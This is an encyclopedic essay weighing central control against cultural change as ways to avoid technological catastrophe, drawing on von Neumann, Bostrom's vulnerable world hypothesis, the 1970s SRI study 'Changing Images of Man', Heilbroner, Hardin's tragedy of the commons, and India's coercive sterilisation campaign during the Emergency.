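# Central control or cultural change: two routes to avoiding technological catastrophe

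## The question and the ideas it rests on

Scientists, philosophers and governments have asked how a civilisation can survive once it has technologies that can destroy cities, spread disease or alter the climate. One answer is central control, in which an authority sets rules on technology, population or conduct for everyone and enforces them through monitoring and penalties. Another is cultural change, a lasting shift, planned or not, in what many people value, expect of one another and think permissible. Societies have used both, often together. The dispute over which one survival mainly depends on goes back at least to the first decade of the nuclear age.

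In *Can We Survive Technology?*, the mathematician John von Neumann (1955) gave an early account of the problem. He was then a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission, and a computer he designed had played a key part in building the hydrogen bomb. He wrote the article for a series in *Fortune* magazine, which had asked public figures to imagine America in 1980. According to the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg (2025), in *Americans to Celebrate*, the series was mostly cheerful and von Neumann's article was the exception.

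Von Neumann thought that the industrial revolution had always caused tension but that, until recently, there had been room to absorb it. Cheaper energy, better control of processes and faster communication made large operations quicker. Human reaction times and habits set the pace of most activities, however, so people used the extra speed to work over wider areas instead of finishing sooner. Firms, armies and states grew, which eased the strain while there was new territory to reach. By the middle of the twentieth century, this growth was approaching the limit set by the size of the earth. The effects appeared first in war. By 1940 even the larger countries of continental Western Europe were too small to take a major military reverse without collapse, and he expected existing nations soon to be as fragile as a state the size of Manhattan would have been against the weapons of 1900. Climate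 control, which he thought was a few decades off, would tie countries together even more closely, because intervention in the Arctic might change the weather of the temperate zones.

Von Neumann called banning the dangerous techniques a "pseudosolution". He argued that useful and harmful techniques lie too close together to separate, and that governments had managed to keep secret military science apart from open science for only about five years at a time. A ban would also have to hold everywhere and permanently, since anyone who broke it would gain an advantage over those who kept it. If an authority could enforce such a ban, the world would already have solved its international problems. He thought the most important objection was that forbidding invention was contrary to "the whole ethos of the industrial age". He could imagine people accepting a ban only after the disasters had happened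 and they had lost faith in technological civilisation, and even the recent wars had not destroyed that faith.

Von Neumann would have preferred nations to give up war as an instrument of policy, which is a cultural change as much as a legal one. But he doubted that the wish for peace would last, because the revulsion that followed the First World War had given way twenty years later in a serious political crisis. He was left to rely on a long series of small, correct decisions, on new political forms that nobody could yet specify, and on the human qualities of patience, flexibility and intelligence. This programme is thin, and the more durable part of the essay is his observation that the two routes are linked, because people will accept drastic control only once their values have changed. He saw little short of catastrophe that would change them.

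### Control, culture and catastrophe

Advocates of central control have wanted to limit how many children people have, which technologies they develop or own, and what they do from day to day. In *The Impact of Science on Society*, the philosopher Bertrand Russell (1952) concluded that a scientific society could be stable if one world government held a monopoly of armed force, if prosperity spread so widely that no region had cause to envy another, if birth rates fell until world population was nearly constant, and if individuals kept room for initiative. Birth rates could fall because a government penalises people who have too many children, or because couples come to want fewer. Either would meet Russell's condition, but the choice of route matters because they differ greatly in how people are treated.

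Cultural change works largely through norms. A norm is a shared expectation about conduct, upheld mainly by conscience and other people's approval or disapproval. When the physicist Leo Szilard saw in the 1930s that a nuclear chain reaction might be possible, he asked colleagues not to publish some of their results on fission, though no law required this. The philosopher Nick Bostrom reports in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that Szilard partly succeeded, but that some scientists wanted to publish their work or felt that openness was a sacred value in science. Central control replaced the norm when the American bomb project brought official secrecy.

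Central control has its own dangers, and Bostrom lists several of them even though his argument favours more of it. A world government might lack legitimacy, meaning that the people it rules might not believe it has a right to their obedience. Control may also conflict with emerging values, which are those gaining ground in a society. Surveys in rich countries from the 1970s recorded one such set of values, which gave priority to personal choice and participation. Control could also lead to lock-in, where nobody can change a set of institutions or values from within for a very long time. Bostrom's example is a world government that is taken over by a pernicious ideology or a special interest group and never again allows the experiments that might reveal a better way.

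How much of this people should risk depends on what the control would prevent. Bostrom is concerned with the devastation of civilisation, which he defines as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts for over a decade. Fifteen per cent of today's population is more than a billion people, and proportionally over twice the combined toll of the two world wars and the Spanish flu. The Great Depression, by comparison, cut world output by an estimated 15 per cent or less, and most of the loss was recovered within a few years. Bostrom set the threshold below human extinction because he wanted to know when the harm is bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to mass surveillance or world government, and he thinks that a nuclear holocaust would qualify.

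*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines civilisational collapse without a numerical threshold, as a large and persistent decline in the organisational, technological, economic and institutional capacities that sustain the present global civilisation. It treats the chance of recovery separately. Anyone applying this definition would have to specify which capacities matter and measure their loss case by case. Bostrom's thresholds are easier to apply but somewhat arbitrary, since the case for prevention would be hardly any weaker if an event killed 14 per cent of humanity rather than 15.

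### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from a large urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and others have been shades of grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which he attributes to luck, and nobody can put a ball back. He counts scientific ideas, institutional designs and ideologies as technology, along with machines, so a cultural innovation could in principle be a black ball too.

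To illustrate, Bostrom asks what would have happened if Szilard had found an easy way to release nuclear energy, say by passing a current through a metal object between two sheets of glass. Szilard could not have persuaded many colleagues to keep quiet without telling them why, which would have spread the secret. A government might have closed the physics departments, but the excluded students would have tried to guess the reason. It might have confiscated glass and batteries, but people would have hidden some, and scraps would have remained for years. In reality, a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both difficult and expensive to make, and by Bostrom's count only nine states had nuclear weapons more than seventy years after Hiroshima, partly because of treaties. That record is some evidence against von Neumann's dismissal of bans. An authority can guard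 a scarce material even after the knowledge of how to use it has spread, but "easy nukes" would not require one.

The vulnerable world hypothesis is the claim that the urn holds at least one black ball. In its exact form, Bostrom holds that if people go on developing technology they will at some point gain capabilities that make devastation extremely likely, unless the world has moved far enough out of the "semi-anarchic default condition". This is his name for the present order, and it has three features:

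- Limited capacity for preventive policing, which is monitoring and intervention that stop a forbidden act before anyone carries it out. No state can make it virtually impossible for an individual or a small group to do something that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
- Limited capacity for global governance, which covers any arrangements, with or without a world government, that can settle the gravest conflicts and commons problems between states.
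- Diverse motives. Many people and states act largely from self-interest, and a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

This list includes motives, which matters for comparing the two routes. When Bostrom first states the hypothesis informally, he names only extraordinary policing and governance as means of escape. His exact version also allows escape through a change in motives large enough that the default condition no longer holds.

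He then sorts vulnerabilities by who does the damage and why. In a Type-1 vulnerability, destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual is enough to devastate civilisation. In the model case, "easy nukes", no single person needs the power to do this, because hundreds of people acting independently would do it by each destroying one city. A more destructive technology can be harder to use and still create this vulnerability. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, most cities would probably escape. If the same five people could as easily make a pathogen that killed billions, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years.

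In a Type-2a vulnerability, powerful actors, usually states, have the means to devastate civilisation and an incentive to use them. During the Cold War, both superpowers came to have forces, notably missile submarines, that were likely to survive an attack and strike back, which discouraged either side from striking first. Bostrom imagines a technology that makes submarines easy to track, in a world where missile launches are also very hard to detect. The side that struck first would suffer relatively little damage, or might believe it would, and mutual fear could drive two governments into a war neither wanted.

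In Type-2b, many people each have an incentive to do something slightly damaging. Bostrom's example is a worse version of global warming, in which the climate is several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases than it really is, and the world faces a rise of 15 or 20°C instead of the roughly 3°C in the forecasts he cites. Drivers and farmers with ordinary motives would cause the disaster.

In Type-0 cases, a technology carries a hidden risk and its discoverers accidentally cause a catastrophe. Bostrom gives the example of a physics experiment that unexpectedly starts to convert ordinary matter into "strange matter" and destroys the planet. Physicists have analysed this possibility and consider it extremely unlikely, but such analyses can be flawed. Before the American Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, scientists calculated a yield of six megatons, but the bomb yielded fifteen because they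 had wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would not contribute. Bostrom limits Type-0 to cases in which even well-coordinated people would have gone ahead because they mistakenly believed that the benefits outweighed the risks. Both an authority with perfect powers of enforcement and a population with the kindest motives could make that mistake. More caution might help, provided that less cautious people did not soon go ahead anyway.

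### The ways out, and whether the world needs one

Bostrom considers four ways to stabilise a vulnerable world: restrict technological development, modify people's preferences, police preventively with extreme reliability, and govern globally. Restriction, policing and governance are mainly forms of central control. Cultural change falls under preference modification, although that also includes re-engineering human nature, which goes well beyond culture. Restriction can also come from a norm, such as the taboo on biological weapons, which Bostrom wants to preserve.

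He rejects a general halt to invention because permanent stagnation would itself be a catastrophe, and prefers to slow dangerous technologies relative to protective ones. He expects changes in people's preferences to give only partial protection, so he relies mainly on policing backed by pervasive surveillance and on global governance strong enough to bind states.

The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, thinks that the urn metaphor has skewed this list by making innovation look like a matter of chance. He wants researchers to map the space of possible technologies, much as a good mechanic carries a mental map of what each part of a car does and which parts are likely to fail. They could then find the black balls in advance and leave them in the urn. He answers the objection that the space is too large by placing the burden of proof on the sceptic.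 This is generous to his own proposal, because the map would have to be accurate in exactly the regions that nobody has explored. A published guide to the dangers would also help people who wanted to cause them. Bostrom makes a similar point about risk assessment in general, which can raise a risk by spreading information about it.

Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true. He claims only that it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false, and he thinks the strength of the resulting argument for stronger control is roughly proportional to the hypothesis's probability. Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, welcomes the open question and offers a rough converse, the "Friendly World Hypothesis". On this view, it is extremely unlikely that anyone will reach capabilities that make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even if the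 default condition persists. Nielsen sees a continuum of positions between the two hypotheses.

Past survival looks like evidence for the friendly end, since a simple recipe for ruining the world might be expected to have come about by accident already. Nielsen grants this some force, but replies that only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of matter have arisen by chance, while someone who understands the subject can go straight to the dangerous ones. He imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sands of magnesium grains, each thinly coated in oxide. Its inhabitants would hardly know fire. They would need a good deal of chemistry to learn that a little oxygen and an intense spark could set the sands alight, with the burning metal drawing further oxygen out of the carbon dioxide. The example shows that a civilisation could be vulnerable for a long time without suspecting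 it, but doesn't make it more probable that ours is.

### Four meanings of "depends mainly on"

People who agree about all of this may still disagree about whether survival depends mainly on control or on culture, because "depends mainly on" has at least four meanings.

It can mean that one route would suffice alone. Bostrom comes close to claiming this for central control. He thinks preventive policing and global governance together would stabilise most vulnerabilities and make it safe to continue technological development. Type-0 accidents are an obvious reason for him to say "most" rather than "all". None of these writers claims as much for cultural change, which in the harder Type-1 cases would have to win over every member of the apocalyptic residual.

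It can also mean that a route is necessary, even if it is far from enough. Bostrom holds that the world must close both gaps, in policing and in global governance, before it has a general ability to cope with black balls. Changed values may still be necessary too, because governments need people who are willing to build the system, staff it and put up with it. Von Neumann's point was that people with the ethos of the industrial age would not be willing.

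Some disagreements are about whether control or cultural change should come first. Bostrom wants the capacity for control in place early, because treaties and surveillance systems take years to set up and a dangerous discovery might give only days or hours of warning. Von Neumann's reasoning implies that a change of outlook has to come before a ban. Their positions are closer than they seem, because Bostrom suggests in a note that if many people became slightly more benevolent, society might settle into a more cooperative pattern that would support stronger governance.

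A foundation or ministry with a limited budget has a narrower question: where would additional effort do the most good? Someone who believes that only global governance can secure civilisation may still conclude that spending another million pounds on it would achieve nothing. Bostrom advises starting with achievable partial measures, such as better tracking of key biological materials and background checks in certain laboratories. He guesses that halving the apocalyptic residual would lower Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. Ćirković thinks deradicalisation is worth pursuing even if it never brings the residual to zero, because it buys time. He also warns that creeping surveillance could radicalise more people and so enlarge the group it is meant to watch. Neither of them estimates costs, and without such estimates it is impossible to tell whether a 5 per cent reduction would be good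 value for money.

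## The 1970s dispute: regulate industrial society or change its values

The US Office of Education launched two policy research centres in 1968 to study possible futures for American society and what schools should do about them. One was at Syracuse University and the other was at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), a non-profit in California that did contract research for industry and the military. Researchers at the SRI centre compared some fifty plausible "future histories" and judged only a handful of them desirable by the usual standards. After further work, they concluded that any of the better ones would probably require fundamental changes in how industrial culture was organised, including its laws, ethics and idea of human nature. Their research, which had begun as a study of schooling, led them to ask whether an industrial society could avoid danger through regulation.

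*Changing Images of Man*, by Cambell, Elgin and colleagues, gives this account of the centre's work. (The title page misprints the mythologist Joseph Campbell's surname as "Cambell".) SRI issued the study as a report in 1974, and Pergamon Press published it as a book in 1982. It is one of the period's fullest statements of the case for cultural change, and it also contains much of the case against, because the editors printed their reviewers' objections in the footnotes.

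### How the centre compared futures

The centre's director, Willis Harman, had taught engineering at Stanford University. He first tried scenarios from the Hudson Institute, the think tank of the defence strategist Herman Kahn. The institute had presented its work on future contexts for education at a seminar for the centres' staff. According to *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies* (Fosbrook, 2017), the Hudson scenarios did little to confirm Harman's view that modern society rested on the wrong principles. Harman then brought in Russell Rhyne, an operations analyst who had worked on counterinsurgency in Thailand and on long-range plans for companies.

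Rhyne divided society into no more than six "sectors", such as the economy, internal politics, and science and technology. For each he listed several alternative conditions, which he called factors. The economy, for example, might be prosperous under free enterprise, depressed under free enterprise or prosperous under government control. A possible future combined one factor from each sector. Analysts then took the factors two at a time and threw out any future containing a pair that could not plausibly exist together. The procedure was appealing because six sectors of six factors each would produce 46,656 possible futures but only 540 pairs to judge. Finally, the analysts arranged the remaining futures into branching "trees" that ran about thirty years ahead, so that each could plausibly grow out of the one before.

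One tree sorted societies by how open they were, from tolerant and decentralised to authoritarian and violent. Another sorted them by how able and willing they were to control their own destiny. In a scenario called "Violence Escalated", trust broke down and the authorities relied more and more on force. In a more hopeful scenario, a large public effort cut pollution and redistributed enough wealth to end poverty in the United States. Fosbrook gives the number of plausible futures as over forty, but the figure in the book is "some fifty".

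The analysts called a future "plausible" if they saw no contradiction among its parts, and "desirable" if they judged it good. These steps do not produce probabilities. A handful of desirable futures out of fifty does not mean a one-in-ten chance of a tolerable one, because the total depends on how finely the analysts divided each sector. Checking conditions in pairs can also miss a contradiction that arises only when three occur together. This kind of tree cannot establish what causes a good outcome either. Even if people had better values on every desirable path, peace and prosperity might have produced those values.

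Fosbrook calls the method scientifically dubious and traces Harman's conviction to an earlier source. Until 1966 Harman had worked at a foundation that studied LSD, which he believed could show people the limits of their ordinary perception. His group's first research notes at SRI, from 1967, already described a growing disenchantment with external authority and a turn to "inner wisdom", four years before Rhyne's first report on his method for the centre came out in 1971. The conclusion may still be right, but the future histories are weak evidence for it because Harman, who commissioned them, already believed it.

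### The case for a new image

In 1972 the Office of Education shifted its centres to more immediate problems, such as teaching disadvantaged children. Harman and his colleagues set up a second centre at SRI, and the Charles F. Kettering Foundation paid for a study of the beliefs that might support a better future. The team wrote the study in about eight months.

Campbell and colleagues define an "image of man" as the set of assumptions people hold about human origins, nature, abilities, relationships and place in the universe. They thought a new image could be ahead of its society and guide the society's development, but that society might later outgrow the image, and policies based on it would then do harm. They believed this had happened with "economic man", who is rational, acquisitive and concerned with his own material welfare. Their evidence for the power of images included research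 on placebos and on how teachers' expectations affect pupils, as well as religious teachings on the power of belief. The better studies concern individuals or classrooms, and the team extended the findings to whole societies mostly by analogy.

Their stronger argument was that ordinary decisions add up to results that nobody chose, such as energy use that grows by 4 per cent a year, spoiled land and work that people find pointless. A company develops a product, a household buys it and an agency passes a rule, each behaving well by the prevailing standards. The team called this the "fundamental anomaly" of industrial society, and found a similar one in countries with central planning. Bostrom later described the same structure in his Type-2b vulnerability, where many people each do slight damage for ordinary reasons. A regulator could in principle correct such results, but the team doubted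 that regulators who shared the goals of growth and efficiency would do so, and they saw that measures against one crisis often made another worse.

### The two futures

The first future, which the team called "technological extrapolationist", continues trends that Kahn and a colleague had listed. Economic and political power becomes more concentrated, experts gain influence, and governments make more use of social and behavioural engineering. People come to see human beings as competitive, aggressive and largely determined by heredity and surroundings. They look to technology to solve their problems and to centralised regulation to control technology.

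The team expected this society to face fiercer competition for dwindling resources, corporations too large for any nation to regulate, a growing danger of sabotage and a market for new security devices. Rising incomes might just about make up for its failures, or its people might welcome severe controls after a series of disruptions. They called this second outcome "friendly fascism", a phrase from the political scientist Bertram Gross, who had imagined a society run by a web of bureaucracies, with elections but no dictator or single party. They thought it would need problems grave enough to justify it, the technical means to shape behaviour, an image of people as machines that needed restraining, and a public that accepted each step because it came gradually and in soothing language. The early signs they listed were the police use of military surveillance equipment, behaviour-changing drugs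 in schools, files on "pre-delinquent" children, and the linking of computer records on credit, employment, tax and crime.

The book thus presents law enforcement mainly as a danger. The team were more torn about technology, where they saw a "control dilemma": scarce resources and powerful inventions called for effective planning, but people had good reason to fear giving governments more power. The team hoped to escape this dilemma by involving citizens in planning at every level, from local to global, and by changing economic incentives so that damaging the environment was no longer profitable. They did not explain what a planning network would do if a large minority refused to comply.

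The policy chapters propose no central limit on births, at a time when the ecologist Garrett Hardin was calling for coercion. For the second future, the team simply assume that the population will stabilise. Elsewhere they admit that population growth may make the fair distribution of resources the hardest problem of all.

In this second future, called "evolutionary transformationalist", people disperse from the great cities, power is less concentrated, and the economy tends towards a steady state without large differences in wealth. Groups use behavioural engineering only on themselves and by choice. People follow an ecological ethic, which extends concern to all life and to future generations, and a "self-realization" ethic, which makes personal growth the purpose of institutions. Corporations would put the fulfilment of the people involved first, the needs of society second and a fair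 profit third.

The team knew the last of these sounded unlikely, and their answer is the most concrete mechanism in the book. They argued that institutions survive only while people grant them legitimacy, and that people can withdraw it. In the mid-eighteenth century it would have seemed preposterous that monarchies would soon have to justify themselves by the consent of the governed. Consumers, workers, environmentalists and rebellious shareholders were now challenging the legitimacy of large companies in the same way. On this account a norm can constrain a company as a regulator would, because a company that ignores it loses customers, staff and political support. But the comparison with monarchy is less reassuring than the team suggested, because people in France and America withdrew legitimacy through revolutions and then wrote the new principle into constitutions and laws that governments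 enforced.

### How to get from one to the other

The team expected the change of values to be painful. To people with the old outlook, an interest in inner experience would look like escapism, and an ethic of love and community would seem to undermine national defence. The team conceded that these fears would be partly realistic, since the rest of the world was not ready for such values and might mistake a partial move towards them for weakness. A nation that changes its values alone is exposed, much as von Neumann had argued that those who keep a ban lose ground to whoever breaks it.

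In the last chapter, mainly Harman's work, Cambell and colleagues compare five strategies.

| Strategy | What its users do | The team's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Restorative | Revive old symbols and institutions | Useful in part, since they found the new image in the Freemasonry of the American founders |
| Stimulative | Back ideas too new for mainstream institutions, such as research on altered consciousness | Worth doing, but may bring disruption if change comes too fast |
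| Manipulative | Change behaviour by reducing people's freedom, openly or covertly | Works, as Nazi Germany demonstrated, but contradicts the aim |
| Persuasive | Convince others that an image is right | Weak while trust in political and scientific leaders is low |
| Facilitative | Help a change that has already begun to proceed with less disorder | The best choice |

The team's case against central control rests mainly on its objection to manipulation. It argues that a society that values self-realisation will resist being conditioned or commanded, so authoritarian measures would be "of doubtful effectiveness" in the long run as well as objectionable. This argument assumes that the new values have already spread. The same measures might work very well in a population that mostly wanted order and comfort, as the team's own account of friendly fascism implies.

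They also accepted more control than this objection suggests. They counted passing laws as a manipulative tactic but exempted it from their criticism. In the last chapter they went further and accepted "the necessity of social controls for the transition period", because economic decline and disorder would raise tensions and somebody would have to hold society together. They relied on a general understanding that the controls were temporary to keep them from becoming permanent, and proposed no expiry date and no body with the power to end them. This is a serious gap, since the same chapter warns of a garrison-police state, and rulers who wanted one could also call their powers transitional.

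### The reviewers' doubts

Michael Marien, of the World Institute in New York, repeatedly told the team that they had little evidence of a new outlook. They had cited surveys of students and executives, demand in public libraries for books on yoga and the occult, and the growth of the "human potential" movement. Marien asked whether the people in favour of cultural survival outnumbered the supporters of the guru Maharaj Ji or of the John Birch Society, an anti-communist group. He suggested comparing the readership of any five "new culture" periodicals with the 175,000 subscribers to *Off/Road Vehicles* magazine, and pointed out that the bestseller list featured Dr Atkins' diet and *The Joy of Sex*. He argued that growth in environmentalism from 3 to 4 per cent of the public would matter little if 80 per cent were ready to vote for their own comfort, and that students seemed to be turning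 to quietism, fundamentalist Christianity and alcohol. He wanted a proper survey of what people thought human beings were and ought to be. The team replied "We agree" and referred him to their closing remarks, where they limit their optimism to what could happen, but they kept their premise that signs of the new image were "increasingly evident".

The team held a related premise that people in crisis most strongly resist the knowledge they most need, and that societies do the same. This would have made Marien's objection hard to settle with any evidence, because indifference to the new image could be taken as a symptom of the crisis when it may simply be disagreement. To their credit, the team stated that their five main premises could not be demonstrated and asked readers to keep checking them.

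The psychologist B. F. Skinner accepted the ecological ethic but called the self-realisation ethic "a rationalization of selfishness". The book prints no reply, although he had identified a weakness in its argument. The team treated the two ethics as complementary, but someone devoted to personal growth may want to travel widely, live in a large house and ignore the neighbours. If enough people lived this way, the self-realisation ethic would add to the pressure on resources that the ecological ethic was supposed to relieve.

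David Cahoon, who taught education in San Francisco, thought that American society was already well into friendly fascism. He expected dissent to bring repression, which would provoke more dissent. He also found the team's picture of the alternative one-sided and romantic. Edgar Dunn, of the research institute Resources for the Future, found no real understanding in the team's work of how organisations would have to change. He argued that simple decentralisation would not work because complex systems need some hierarchy to manage information, with parts that are partly independent of the centre.

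By 1982, the editors disliked the book's "tone of preaching" and wished they had presented the findings more objectively, though they still agreed with most of the book.

### Heilbroner's prediction and its critics

Contrary to SRI's hopes, the economist Robert Heilbroner feared in *An Inquiry into the Human Prospect* (1974) that people would not change enough and that authoritarian rule would follow. Dunn (1975), who had reviewed the SRI draft, summarises the argument in a reply, *Heilbroner's Historicism versus Evolutionary Possibilities*. In Dunn's summary, Heilbroner began with the threats of population outrunning food, nuclear war between rich and poor nations, and thermal pollution of the globe. He argued that meeting these threats would require people to dismantle the industrial process. Capitalism and socialism both depend on growth, so neither could do this, and societies would return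 to an authoritarian traditionalism of the kind that had managed stable economies in the past. Heilbroner also claimed that people have a deep need to identify with political authority, and that their bond with future generations is too weak to make them accept sacrifices freely.

The political scientist William Ophuls reached a similar view of authority in *Ecology and the Politics of Scarcity* (1977). He argued that abundance had made liberal individualism and democracy possible, and that a return to scarcity would undermine them. But he also wanted people to live more frugally, so he does not belong wholly to either camp.

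Heilbroner and the SRI team both thought that industrial society could not continue as it was, and their main disagreement was over his last claim. If people can come to care about future generations, they may accept limits as a matter of conscience; otherwise, someone will have to impose them. Neither side had much evidence on how far or how fast concern for the future can grow.

Dunn rejected the assumption that history had only these outcomes. He accused Heilbroner of "historicism", the philosopher Karl Popper's term for treating the future as already fixed by the present. Such a prophecy could also fulfil itself, because people who believed authoritarian rule was inevitable would stop looking for alternatives. Dunn was not optimistic about technology, and he expected the complexity of nature and society to frustrate social engineers as well.

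Dunn based his positive argument on evolution. Most species adapt by specialising for one environment, which leaves them vulnerable when it changes. Human beings have more often made what he called generalising adaptations, such as markets, cities, corporations, courts and organised science, which widen the range of conditions they can handle. When existing organisations can't deal with a problem, people build larger or more flexible ones. Dunn argued that capitalism and socialism are abstractions, which can neither adapt nor fail to, and that Heilbroner should have examined the firms, agencies and governments that do the adapting. He also thought ecological limits would probably affect one place at a time, which would give people a chance to learn.

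Dunn's history is a good reply to Heilbroner's certainty, but it supports the case for cultural change less than it may seem to. Several of the adaptations he describes, including the nation state and legislative institutions, extended central control. He also leaves out most of the societies that failed to adapt, and many successes on a smaller scale cannot establish that people will manage a global problem.

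Victor Ferkiss, another political scientist, had answered Heilbroner at a symposium in Washington in October 1974. According to Dunn, Ferkiss argued that a species as complex as ours has buffers that would tend to prevent a sudden decline. He conceded that humanity might cross an ecological threshold it had not noticed, but thought nothing could be done about a danger nobody could detect. That was too resigned, because people can look for thresholds and leave a margin of safety when they do not know where one lies.

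### What came true

The SRI team wrote that society could be stable in about 1990 only if its institutions and habits had by then changed to fit the new image. In 1990 large American companies still put profit first and the government still aimed at growth, yet the country had neither collapsed economically nor become a garrison-police state. Harman's associates might have answered that environmental laws and new attitudes had partly transformed society, but the book had called for far more change.

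Some of the trends it reproduced held up well. One chart projected a world population of 6.1 billion in 2000, which was almost exactly right. The energy trends did not hold up as well. O. W. Markley, who directed the project, noted in the later edition that the charts dated from before the oil embargo and the price rises that followed. American energy use grew much more slowly after 1973, mostly because fuel cost more, and partly because of rules such as the fuel-economy standards that Congress passed in 1975. Both sides of the dispute had underrated prices as a way to change conduct, since drivers could respond to them by buying smaller cars without changing their values.

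The team correctly predicted that governments and companies would link their records on individuals. It is harder to decide whether this amounts to friendly fascism, because Gross's definition allowed for elections, legislatures and several parties, so a society could fit much of his description and still be one that most people would call free. The expected change in values came slowly and unevenly. Surveys recorded a growing preference for personal choice and participation, but conservative Christianity also gained political strength in the United States, which was closer to what Marien had observed. Fosbrook records that by the late 1970s SRI's consulting arms were distributing Harman's alternative futures to multinational corporations that paid for the service. Marien had warned the team about this kind of co-optation when they took corporate talk of "humanistic capitalism" at face value.

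Heilbroner's main prediction has failed so far. No rich country dismantled its industry, and there was no nuclear war between rich and poor. Soviet socialism did collapse, but most of the countries that abandoned it moved towards markets and elections, at least at first. Some governments in poorer countries imposed drastic controls, above all on births, while trying to industrialise faster. The absence of a sudden collapse fits what Dunn and Ferkiss expected, but it is a weak test of their view because neither named a date or a level of damage that would have proved that view wrong.

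## Population: coercive limits and changed wishes

When Heilbroner and the SRI team wrote, world population had just gone through its fastest growth on record. It rose from about 2.5 billion in 1950 to 3.5 billion in 1968, and by then it was growing by some 2 per cent a year, a rate that doubles a population in 35 years. Writers on technology worried about this growth because the harm a technology does depends partly on how many people use it. In the early 1970s the biologist Paul Ehrlich and the physicist John Holdren expressed this idea as a formula in which environmental impact equals population times consumption per head times the damage done by each unit of consumption. Another biologist, Barry Commoner, replied that in the United States new products such as synthetic pesticides and detergents had added far more to pollution than new people had.

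Others feared hunger and war. Ehrlich predicted in *The Population Bomb* (1968) that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. This did not happen, largely because harvests grew faster than he expected. Heilbroner thought hungry countries might use nuclear weapons to blackmail rich ones. Russell had also wanted a nearly constant population.

### Hardin's herders

In *The Tragedy of the Commons* (*Science*, 1968), Garrett Hardin argued for compulsory limits on births. He denied that better farming or new sources of energy could solve the problem of population growth, because a finite world can support only a finite population. Growth must stop at some point, and he thought it should stop well short of the maximum, because people living at the limit would have energy only for staying alive.

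To explain why people would not stop voluntarily, he asked the reader to imagine a pasture open to all. A herder who adds an animal keeps everything it earns, while everyone who uses the pasture shares the damage from overgrazing. Suppose there are ten herders, and each extra animal earns its owner 1 but does 2 worth of damage. The owner bears a tenth of the damage, 0.2, and comes out 0.8 ahead. If all ten add an animal, each gains 1 and loses 2. Even if they all foresee this, each still does best by adding an animal, whatever the others do.

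Hardin thought parents were in much the same position. They enjoyed their children, while the welfare state spread the cost of feeding and schooling them across everyone. He admitted there would be no public problem if every family lived on its own resources and the children of improvident parents starved, but no modern society would allow that. He therefore rejected the United Nations' position that each family should decide its own size.

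Hardin also rejected appeals to conscience, for two reasons. He thought people who hear such an appeal suspect a trick, because they will be openly blamed if they ignore it and will look like fools if they hold back when others do not. He also argued, following the physicist Charles Galton Darwin, that these appeals defeat themselves. People who respond to them have fewer children than people who don't, so if children tend to take after their parents, the responsive will make up a smaller share of each generation until hardly any are left. Hardin said this would happen whether the attitude passed on through genes or through upbringing.

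Garrett Hardin's remaining option was "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon by the majority of the people affected". He modelled it on taxes and parking meters, which nobody enjoys but most people accept because they know that a voluntary system would favour the selfish. He did not say what the penalty for an extra child should be, or what to do in a country where the majority would not agree. His story of isolated herders also leaves out the possibility that communities could look after a shared pasture or fishery under rules of their own, as the political scientist Elinor Ostrom later documented in many cases.

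Fertility has fallen by more than half since the claim about conscience was made. In the late 1960s the average woman had about five children. Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick (2026), in *Terra Incognita*, conclude that humanity is now probably below replacement fertility, the level that keeps a population steady in the long run. Qazinform reports in *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time* that they put the world rate at no more than 2.19 children per woman in 2026, against a replacement level of about 2.20. The UN's 2024 projections put the rate slightly higher, at 2.23. The differences between these recent figures are well within measurement error, which is far too small to explain the fall from five.

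Selection of the kind Hardin described can't have mattered much over this period. Hundreds of millions of people who grew up in large families went on to have small ones, having picked up the idea from schools, neighbours, employers or television. Upbringing does not pass on attitudes reliably enough for his argument to hold. Whether such selection matters over the very long run is still an open question. Darwin spoke of hundreds of generations, and groups such as the Amish, who have large families and keep most of their children in the faith, are growing quickly. But such a slow process did not justify starting to coerce people in 1968.

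The fall in birth rates doesn't show that appeals to conscience work either, because few couples limited their families for the sake of the planet. Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick speculate that modern societies have made large families more expensive and childlessness easier. In Hardin's pasture analogy, the herdsman no longer gains by adding an animal. Most of Hardin's argument depends on his assumption that the wish for children is fixed.

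### India's Emergency

India was the first democracy to try mass coercion. Indira Gandhi's government declared a state of emergency in June 1975, jailed opponents and censored the press. Her son Sanjay, who held no government office, made sterilisation one of his personal campaigns. In April 1976 the health minister, Karan Singh, announced a population policy that raised the payments for sterilisation, tied some central funding to each state's results and let states make the operation compulsory. Two years earlier, he had led a delegation to a UN conference in Bucharest that called development the best contraceptive. Maharashtra's legislature passed a bill for compulsory sterilisation after three children, but it never came into force.

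Officials hardly needed such a law. They gave teachers, policemen and clerks quotas of people to bring in for the operation, and stopped the pay of those who fell short. They made ration cards, licences, loans and medical treatment depend on a sterilisation certificate. In Delhi the authorities were demolishing slums at the same time. The anthropologist Emma Tarlo found in the housing files that displaced families could get a plot of land by being sterilised or by paying somebody else to be (*Unsettling Memories*, 2003). This shifted the burden from the poor to people who were poorer still. Police also used force. In November 1976 they surrounded Uttawar, a mainly Muslim village in Haryana, and took its men away, many of them for vasectomies.

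Official statistics record 1.35 million sterilisations in the year to March 1975, 2.7 million in the next and about 8.3 million in the year to March 1977, roughly three-quarters of them on men. The Shah Commission, which the next government set up to investigate the Emergency, received reports of more than 1,700 deaths after the operation and more than 500 sterilisations of unmarried people.

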